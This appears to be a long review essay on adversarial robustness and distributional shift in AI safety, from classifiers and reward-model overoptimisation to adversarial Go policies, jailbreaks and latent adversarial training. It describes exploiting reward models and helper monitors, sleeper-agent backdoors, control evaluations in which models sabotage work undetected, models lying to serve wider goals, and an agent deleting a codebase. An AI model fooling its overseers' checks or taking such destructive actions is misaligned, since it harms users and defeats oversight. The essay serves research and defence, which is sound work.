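Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues had set a very strict threshold, rejecting anything that scored above roughly 0.002, so four versions of the classifier each missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries. The threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, but the generator could try again, and human raters thought the continuations that passed were about as good as unfiltered ones. The difference between two and three errors is too small to distinguish the classifiers,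 so only the attacks showed any benefit from adversarial training. This supports Christiano's argument for using an adversary to find failures too rare for random tests to measure.

The remaining failures seemed milder. In a small sample, the worst passage that the original classifier missed mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst that the final one missed only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they got descriptions of more blatant injuries past it than the contractors had. Most passages that fooled it also fooled the earlier versions, which suggests that adversarial training had left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

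Doubling the time an attacker needs to find a failure is a modest gain for a system that should never fail. Starting from 26 minutes, that time would have to double about twelve more times to reach a full working year. The classifier had only 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do substantially better, though they thought it would still fail to understand many things that people understand.

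### When training itself searches for errors

The second concern is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some strange kind of answer, this training can make the language model more likely to give it.

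In the argument for adversarial robustness, the reward model is the classifier under attack and the system in training is the attacker. The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For similar reasons, Amodei and colleagues had proposed counterexample resistance, and Taylor and colleagues had proposed conservative concepts.

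One critic in the alignment community, who shared Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about the motives for research on adversarial examples, considered this a loose analogy because an attacker chooses an input that the model gets wrong, while an optimising system chooses one that scores highly. If the model gets the high-scoring input wrong, the problem is ordinary error, perhaps made worse by distributional shift. The critic added that any classifier that makes mistakes has adversarial examples in the broad sense, so a complete solution would require perfect accuracy.

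The critic proposed a more direct test. A program receives some labelled values of a hidden function f, which represents what its operator wants, and a set F of permitted inputs. It picks the input x̂ that it expects to have the highest value, and its score depends on the regret:

$$\text{regret}=\max_{x\in F} f(x)-f(\hat{x}).$$

Most inputs have negative values, as most random actions by a powerful system would be harmful. The program can abstain and receive a value of 0. If it thinks an input has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −20, the average is −1.1, so it should abstain. Organisers can add noise to the labels, or create a distributional shift by choosing a set F that contains few labelled inputs. The usual adversarial setting is an odd special case in which F contains only two inputs, picked by someone who has studied the program.

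This proposal is closer to the early safety lists than the norm-bounded problem is, because it includes unfamiliar inputs and a way to decline. But its results would depend on how its designers chose f and F.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an experiment with much the same structure, but without the option to abstain. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, so the researchers could look up the true score of any answer. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

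They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the system from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two systems give every answer with the same probability and grows as they diverge. If d is its square root, the gold score R follows

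$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. In both cases, the gold score rises at first and later falls, although the proxy's own score keeps rising.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. The KL divergence for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

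Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true score. With equal variances this is half a point, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy's but never falls. Gao and colleagues mainly blame distributional shift. In the training data, for example, longer answers might always be better, so the proxy learns to prefer length and goes on preferring it after the answers have become too long. They did not think their models were capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

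These results support the critic's account of the mechanism. Nobody selected an answer because the proxy was wrong about it, and the failures came from unfamiliar inputs. The results give less support to the conclusion that the two problems have little in common. Optimisation favours the answers that the proxy scores highest, including those it overrates, so the proxy has to stay accurate under search even though nobody is attacking it. Best-of-n sampling shows how little optimisation is needed, because it only selects from answers that the original language model produced.

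Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

They also considered a remedy that resembles adversarial training, in which people label the system's new answers from time to time and developers train a new reward model on them. If the total distance d is divided equally among k such rounds, and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an improvement of

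$$\beta\,d\log k.$$

With β = 0.2, d = 4 and four rounds, the gain would be about 1.1 points. They derived this without testing it, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

The gold model was also a simplification, since real judges can make mistakes that a system learns to exploit. But the rise and fall do not seem to depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the work of Gao and colleagues as its closest experimental precursor.

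### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

The injury classifier and the reward models were far from superhuman, so more capable systems might not have shared their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because it plays far better than any person, trained against an opponent throughout and looks ahead before each move.

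In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. The researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves but could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. A hand-written rule stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the protected version.

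The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99%, and it often detected the danger just one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing without the protective rule at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much KataGo searches ahead, and at this setting it plays well above human level. Training the adversary took just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

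More search only partly protected KataGo. Even when it used 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary was generally so weak that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

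Earlier attacks on game-playing agents, such as those of Huang and colleagues on Pong, altered the agent's observations. In this attack, KataGo's input was accurate, but its opponent steered the game into positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly, so the attack has no counterpart to ε. The result combines the two meanings of robustness, because an adversary deliberately produced situations that KataGo's training had not prepared it for.

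From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against an updated network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against each of three defences: KataGo's continued training on hand-picked positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network (a vision transformer).

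| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | Makes the program give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
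| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and attacks generally took more computation than before. But that adversary had used less than 5% of the computation used for its opponent. The defended programs had learned to handle particular rings but not the general pattern, and most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring, which a novice can learn to counter after a short explanation.

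Tseng and colleagues also had to define robustness without a norm. They asked that a program make no losing blunder that a person would avoid, that an adversary need a lot of computation to learn to beat it, and, more tentatively, that the program be able to overcome its weaknesses by computing for longer. None of the defended programs was as robust as a human player. As with image classifiers, defending against a fixed attack was far easier than defending against one designed for the defence. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

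The Go programs the researchers attacked may be unusual because they had learned mainly by playing themselves. But KataGo is a counterexample to the simplest form of the hope that superhuman average performance brings good worst-case performance.

### Helpers that the main system can fool

FAR AI, a non-profit that employed several of the researchers on both Go papers, drew a broader conclusion in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It argues that most alignment plans use helper models to train or check the main system, such as the reward model in RLHF or an interpretability tool used to look for hidden goals. If the main system can exploit the helper, the plan may fail even without outside interference.

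The danger depends on the main system's ability to fool the helper and its incentive to do so. FAR AI rated RLHF as high risk because training rewards the main system for raising the helper's score, whether or not the answers are good. It gave the same rating to proposals in which AI systems help people judge work they can't assess alone. It considered imitation of human examples less risky, since the system gains nothing by fooling anyone, but this method reaches only about human level. Using a tool only for a final check also creates less incentive. However, developers are unlikely to throw away an expensive system after one failed check. If they keep adjusting its training until it passes, they may select a system that fools the tool.

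The essay treats these ratings as subjective, and the evidence for them is uneven. The reward-model experiments support the RLHF rating fairly directly, since ordinary optimisation was enough to exploit the proxy. The Go results are less direct evidence, because researchers trained an adversary specifically to defeat one opponent.

FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society), a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if bounded losses were still possible. The history of cryptography was one reason for hope, because codebreakers defeated ciphers for decades but a standard adopted in 2001 has so far withstood intense scrutiny.

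FAR AI worried less about an aligned main system that outsiders could sometimes fool than about a vulnerable helper, because the helper's errors could affect the goals the main system learned. It was therefore most enthusiastic about alignment methods that would still work with vulnerable helpers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls image classification "a poor proxy for transformative AI" and Lp perturbations "a limited threat model". It recommends that robustness research study highly capable systems under realistic attacks and measure whether robustness improves as quickly as general ability when models grow.

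FAR AI still used the norm-bounded results as evidence. A decade of work on a simple version of the problem had brought only modest progress, so FAR AI was pessimistic about harder versions. Carlini and colleagues had recommended using such results in the same way, treating failure on small changes as more informative than success.

### Rare events and adversaries on the same list

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave adversarial robustness a more prominent place than the lists of safety problems from 2015 to 2017 had. It divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which covers risks in how people handle AI systems. Two of its four authors had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

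Their section on robustness has two halves, one on rare and extreme events and the other on adversaries. One example of a rare event is the stock market crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to unusual conditions and wiped out a trillion dollars in minutes. They also use stop signs as an example, but the cases are harder to list than the altered signs in defence papers. A sign may be on a shirt, on the side of a bus or on an open gate, or a traffic officer may be holding it upside down, and in each case a car should ignore it. Detecting unfamiliar inputs comes under monitoring, so the two parts of Amodei and colleagues' original request, to perform well or to give a warning, are in different sections.

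Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems help research, but warn against focusing too heavily on any single one and name the Lp problem as the current focus. They recommend studying visible attacks, attacks the defender does not know in advance, and systems that adapt while in use. They also suggest that training against the worst environments an adversary can devise might prepare a system for rare natural ones. The image experiments offer only limited support for this, since training against small changes helped with some shifts and hurt with others. But the adversaries in those experiments could change only the pixels, not the environment, so the experiments leave the broader idea largely untested.

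The 2021 paper was for an academic audience. In a 2022 post on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, Hendrycks made a more ambitious case for the field. One AI system might learn a model of human values, and another might try to maximise the model's score. The second system may find any exploitable errors in the model, but if the model is hard enough to exploit, the easiest way to raise the score may be to do what people actually value. Systems that watch for destructive behaviour would also need to be hard to exploit.

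Hendrycks also favoured continued work on images because he thought attacks on them gave a better idea of what defending against a powerful optimiser would involve. Gradient-based attacks on images were far stronger than the attacks then available on text. This is a good argument for studying strong searches, but it does not explain why the changes to an image should be small, and Hendrycks wanted defences against large and unexpected changes.

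His post rates each research area from one to three dots. Adversarial robustness received three for importance, two for tractability and one for neglectedness. Anomaly detection, which includes out-of-distribution detection, received the same ratings except for a two for neglectedness. To illustrate the difference, Hendrycks noted that one paper on adversarial robustness had over 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had a little over 1,000. The criticisms he recorded included the loss of ordinary accuracy, how little knowledge carried over between work on images and work on text, and the possibility that two sufficiently intelligent systems would collude instead of testing each other.

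### The wrong goal in a new place

Some alignment failures can occur without an attacker or a mistaken reward. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. Other researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

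The standard example comes from Lauro Langosco and others, who trained an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels. The reward had also been correct, since the agent had earned it only by reaching the coin.

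"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent could not learn from training which goal its designers meant. The tank classifier that relied on brightness had the same problem with labels. Small perturbations of the training images would not have helped, because the coin would have stayed at the end of the level. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

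Rohin Shah and others at DeepMind collected further examples in 2022. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, alongside a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner instead of finding the right order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties, even though it could observe the penalties.

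Goal misgeneralisation is close to what Christiano had called a malign failure, although missing the coin in CoinRun is harmless. His adversary could expose the agent's fault by moving the coin once, if it were allowed to redesign the level. An adversary limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 could not move the coin.

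## What became of both problems in language models and agents

Much of the recent work on both problems concerns large language models and the agents built on them, which can take actions such as running programs or sending email. A limit of 8/255 per pixel has no direct equivalent for text, though researchers have used norm limits inside the network. The concerns of the 2016 lists carried over more easily, because a chatbot that anyone can use constantly encounters unfamiliar situations.

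### Why a small radius means little for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attack like PGD changes pixel values in small steps, which doesn't work on tokens because a token can only be replaced with a different token. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

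A limit on the number of changed words would resemble an L0 limit. It would be a poor measure of changes in meaning, like the norms under which a shifted digit counts as a large change. For example, it could allow someone to reverse an instruction by adding "not" but rule out a translation that changes every word and preserves the meaning.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, identify a deeper mismatch. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so a limit was needed to stop the attacker from simply replacing a cat with a dog. A developer who wants a chatbot never to give instructions for a weapon wants this whatever the prompt, so there is no original input to stay close to. The requirement is roughly

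$$C(x,y)=0\quad\text{for every prompt }x\text{ and every answer }y\text{ that the model gives,}$$

where C is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. This looks more like Christiano's condition on catastrophes than like the min-max formula.

Somebody still has to decide what C is. Early tests looked for certain stock phrases in the answer, and most later ones use another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. A defence that filters answers with a model much like the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. People who are not experts also have trouble, for instance in telling whether instructions for a bomb would work.

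Some researchers think the new problem is easier in one respect, because a chatbot can refuse to give certain information in any context, whereas a classifier must never call a cat guacamole but still recognise real guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take so many forms that "never giving it" is hard to define or check. A chatbot that refuses everything would also never give the information, just as a classifier that always abstains would never call a cat guacamole, so any test has to measure usefulness as well.

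The search for errors has become less automated. Programs found worse errors in image classifiers than people could, but people still found the strongest attacks on language models, so these models have no real counterpart to AutoAttack. Companies also update many of the leading models without announcing it, which makes results hard to repeat. Adaptive testing still defeats many published safeguards, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that developers have greatly increased the effort required.

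### The norm ball inside the network

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its layers transform these into further lists called activations. These numbers can change by small amounts, so a researcher can run PGD on them. Doing so puts into practice Christiano's idea of letting an adversary alter a model's internal computations.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f and a later part g, and put the perturbation between them:

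$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is the 2017 min-max formula with δ moved, but it has a different purpose. Casper and colleagues wanted models that cope with shifts nobody has identified in advance, and were not worried about attackers who could access the activations. They expected a small internal change to trigger failures that would otherwise require a very unusual input.

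Their results depended on the task. On ImageNet, they measured the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under 18 attacks not used in training. Latent training improved this trade-off 68% more than perturbing the pixels did. On Redwood Research's stories about injuries, the advantage was only 1.1%. In text generation, latent training removed planted backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) better than embedding-space training with one dataset and worse with another. They didn't test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

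Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did test this, using an attacker with a specific target. Each training example contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The procedure has two alternating steps. First, PGD looks for the internal change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y_{\text{harmful}}\big).$$

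It changes the activations at four layers, each with its own L2 limit, and only at the positions of the request. With those changes in place, training makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on ordinary conversations, and in the Llama 3 experiments they penalised it for departing from its original answers. They chose ε by trying several values.

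The table gives their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last row is for latent training combined with a similar method that perturbs the embeddings. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Training | Harmful answers to direct requests | Average success of five attacks | Most successful attack | MMLU | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
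| Original model | 8.6% | 21.8% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 0% | 7.2% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Refusal, embedding and latent training | 0% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

None of the five attacks appeared in training, so the protection extended to unfamiliar attacks. However, the method lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points and used nine times as much computation as refusal training. Because the last row adds two methods at once, it doesn't show how much the latent part contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues could still break the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult. They also estimated that, in some cases, most of the answers the automatic judge marked as harmful were not harmful, so the true rates may be lower.

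Usefulness fell far more in a later test of the embedding method. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, allowed each token's embedding to move by an L2 distance of at most 0.05. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older reference model, adjusted for length. The attack figures are averages over six attacks.

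| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Preferred answers, before | Preferred answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

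These figures come from the baseline against which Fu and Wang compared their proposed variant. The variant made Vicuna and Mistral considerably more useful than the baseline did, but it made the other four models slightly or much less useful. It is unclear why Sheshadri and colleagues' models lost so little usefulness by comparison. The penalty for departing from the original answers may have helped, and multiple-choice questions can miss a decline in the quality of longer answers.

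Fu and Wang also offer an explanation of why small internal changes protect against arbitrary text. They study a simplified model that learns a linear rule from N examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters M of the examples by up to ρ. They prove that

$$\text{risk}\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the σᵢ measure how much the embedding stretches its input in different directions. A larger training radius ε lowers the bound. However, at the radius of 0.05 used in the experiments, ε⁴ is only 0.00000625. If the smallest σ were 1, this would lower the first term by less than a thousandth of a percent. The theorem therefore suggests a direction for the effect, but probably doesn't explain its size.

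Another negative result concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material that an agent reads. *SecPO* (2026) compares six versions of embedding-space training with training on a fixed set of text attacks, and none balanced security and usefulness better. In one version, increasing the attack steps from five to ten reduced the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also reduced accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test from 45.2% to 25.9%. *MixAT* (2025) combines internal perturbations with text attacks, on the grounds that training on either alone generalises less well.

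Using a fixed radius may be part of the difficulty. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for technical AI safety proposals, objects that the inputs behind rare and terrible behaviour may produce activations far from any in the training data. A ball of radius ε around familiar activations would miss them. The ball also treats all directions alike. If one internal value normally varies by about 10 across inputs and another by about 0.1, a perturbation of size 1 barely changes the first but can push the second to levels that no real text produces. Open Philanthropy suggests stretching the ball to match how activations vary. Casper and colleagues had already tried a simple rescaling of this kind and seen no clear difference, so a solution may need a more detailed model of which internal states are possible.

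### Safety training in unfamiliar conditions

Amodei and colleagues asked for models that either perform well on an unfamiliar distribution p∗ or signal that they can't. In safety training, p₀ consists of the examples from which a model learns what to refuse, and p∗ is whatever people later ask it.

The Llama 3 experiment shows that a test on p₀ can reveal little about robustness to attacks. Refusal training eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, so a developer who tested only direct requests would have seen a perfect score. But the success rate of one of the five attacks rose from 8.9% before this training to 14.3% after it.

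Inputs can shift without an attacker, for example when users write in a different language. Translating a request changes the input but not the right response, so this is covariate shift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites four studies from 2024 for the finding that language models tend to be less safe in languages with relatively little training text. Reweighting the examples would help little here because there are relatively few in those languages, just as the office robot's developer could not learn much from a single photograph of a pet.

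Agentic tasks are another unfamiliar setting. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, the same language models are often more willing to carry out harmful requests as agents than as chatbots, so good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence about behaviour with tools.

Length of use also matters, because developers test many safeguards on short exchanges. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months and many separate chats, ChatGPT gave the teenager harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A single case cannot show that the length of use caused the failure, but testing one exchange at a time would not have measured the accumulated harm.

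The clearest example, though also the most artificial, comes from Evan Hubinger and others. They trained a model to behave harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could strengthen this behaviour instead of removing it. If the adversary never finds the trigger, the training does not push the model to lose the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues present targeted latent training as a solution because it can work without knowledge of the trigger. But in some of Casper and colleagues' experiments with untargeted perturbations, latent training also strengthened planted behaviours.

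### Knowing when not to answer

A chatbot has an option that the classifier in the min-max formula lacked, because it can say "I don't know". Whether it gains by doing so depends on the scoring. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

$$p-(1-p)k>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

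If the penalty k for a wrong answer is 3, a model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. If k is 0, it should always guess. Tests like MMLU count only correct answers, so k is 0 and their scores cannot distinguish a model that recognises its limits from one that guesses confidently. These tests are also among the standard measures of usefulness in the experiments above.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that the leading models make up false statements less often than before. This is progress, but not quite what MIRI's researchers were asking for, because a model that makes fewer errors because it has learned more may still give no warning when it reaches a question it can't answer. The Consensus also distinguishes false statements that result from a model's failure to form an accurate assessment from those that conflict with its own internal assessment, and the two kinds call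 for different remedies. Researchers have now documented cases where a model made the second kind of statement because it served some wider goal. A method that detects uncertainty could catch the first kind but miss the second, because a model may not be uncertain when it contradicts its own assessment.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The helicopter and power grid examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" have a modern counterpart in agents with access to people's files and accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, though the headline of the news report it cites describes a Replit coding tool that wiped a database. Either way, the agent took a destructive step its user had not anticipated.

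The parallel with safe exploration is only partial. The agents of 2016 did damage while trying out actions to learn, whereas a coding agent has usually finished its training and is trying to complete a task. In both cases, the agent acts without knowing all the consequences, and one mistake can outweigh many successes. Even an agent that makes an irreversible mistake in only one action out of 10,000 has a 63% chance of making at least one within ten days, if it takes 1,000 actions a day and the mistakes are independent.

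Sandboxing restricts what an agent can affect, much as bounded exploration kept the quadcopter high above the ground. The agenda's companion report on agents adds principles such as least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), the ability to interrupt the agent, and human oversight. The main difficulty is that users want agents to work on real files and accounts, and an agent that can't change anything important is of little use for many jobs.

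*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* states that established methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The 2016 lists treated safe exploration mainly as an unsolved technical problem, but for agents in 2026 it depends partly on whether companies use the methods they already have.

### How current agendas treat shift and attack

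The two meanings of robustness now often appear in one definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* defines robust systems as those that "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances", including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make them fail. Its example is a jailbreak. One of its seven subsections on designing and building systems is about adversarial robustness, and none is specifically about distributional shift.

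Shift does appear elsewhere in the agenda. A passage on red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for a system's failures, describes a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, even though nobody is attacking it. The passage on robustness testing also covers both unprecedented events and malicious users.

Ziosi and colleagues also put failures "under distributional shift or adversarial conditions" under one heading. They start with generalisation to unfamiliar data but mostly discuss attacks, and they describe the main challenge for adversarial robustness as reducing the success rate of attacks. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of one of the two documents and an author of the other, so they are not independent evidence of a consensus.

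Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, distinguishes more sharply between "safety", which covers failures that nobody is trying to cause, and "security", which covers those that an adversary brings about. It cares more about the first. It also prefers to fund work on competent violations, where a model effectively pursues a goal its developer tried to forbid, because it expects simple mistakes to become rarer as models improve. The distinction between competent violations and simple mistakes is close to Christiano's distinction between malign and benign failures. According to *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months.

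Even so, the call puts both kinds of failure in one research area, "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment". The announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, lists that area under "Adversarial Machine Learning". The field's main method is adversarial training, which, according to the guide, generalises poorly in language models and harms their general abilities. The guide includes a request for alternatives.

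*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems. It groups the causes under selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift, and the safety problems under security, fairness, trustworthiness and democracy. In some matches, a method for handling a type of shift also serves a safety goal. In others, the two problems have such similar definitions that researchers can use methods for either one on the other.

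One of their matches links covariate shift, which they call individual selection bias, with data pruning. Pruning means choosing a small part of a dataset so that a model trained on it does about as well as one trained on everything. If S is the selection rule, the model learns from

$$P_{\text{selected}}(x)=P_{\text{original}}(x\mid S=1)$$

and must perform well on the original distribution, so there is a real shift between training and use. Liu and colleagues count this as a safety matter because cheaper training lets more researchers examine AI systems.

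The mathematics is sound, but this match leaves out the hardest part of the 2016 problem, which is that the developer of the office robot lacks the data from the target distribution that someone pruning a dataset already has. The scheme also uses "security" in an unusual sense, to mean using AI to protect systems from cyberthreats.

### Useful habits or lost time

On a favourable reading of this history, researchers learned how to test AI systems during the years they spent on small perturbations. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary performance does not, since even systems with superhuman accuracy could fall to the level of random guessing under attack. Rando and colleagues draw the same distinction for language models, warning that newer models may have improved on average without improving much in the worst case. Casper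 and colleagues tested their method on attacks they had kept out of training, as critics of the norm-bounded problem had advised in 2018.

Control evaluations carry the idea further. As Open Philanthropy describes them, one team designs a system for getting useful work out of AI models, while another team controls the models and tries to sabotage the work without being caught. This tests whether the safeguards would hold if the models were working against their developers. It resembles an adaptive attack with the model as the attacker, but does not involve a perturbation bound ε. Some of the credit for this approach belongs to computer security, where testing defences by attacking them was a tradition long before 2013.

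Researchers have also not always practised the habits they learned. Rando and colleagues, two of whom had broken many of the image defences, report that the first evaluations of some language-model defences overstated their robustness as well.

The less favourable reading is that work on small perturbations delayed work on the broader problem. The attention that current agendas give to attacks is consistent with this, but another likely explanation is that researchers can produce attacks whenever they need them, while they have to find accidental failures. Open Philanthropy would like someone to look for inputs from real use that trigger harmful goal-directed behaviour, and notes that the challenge would be finding a large enough set of records of what agents did. The ease of producing attacks also helped small perturbations attract so much work. Attacks are still easy to produce without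 the norm limit, so the limit may be only partly responsible for any delay.

Rando and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from the years of work on norm-bounded perturbations. They worry that researchers studying language models have largely skipped simplified problems and can no longer tell whether they are making progress. For scientific work, they recommend formal, well-defined subproblems like the norm-bounded one, and they argue that a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones. They also note the counterargument that researchers are finally working on the real problem, which was always going to be harder to measure.

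The first reading has more direct support because the testing practices appear in later work. The second depends on what researchers would otherwise have studied, and there is little evidence about that.
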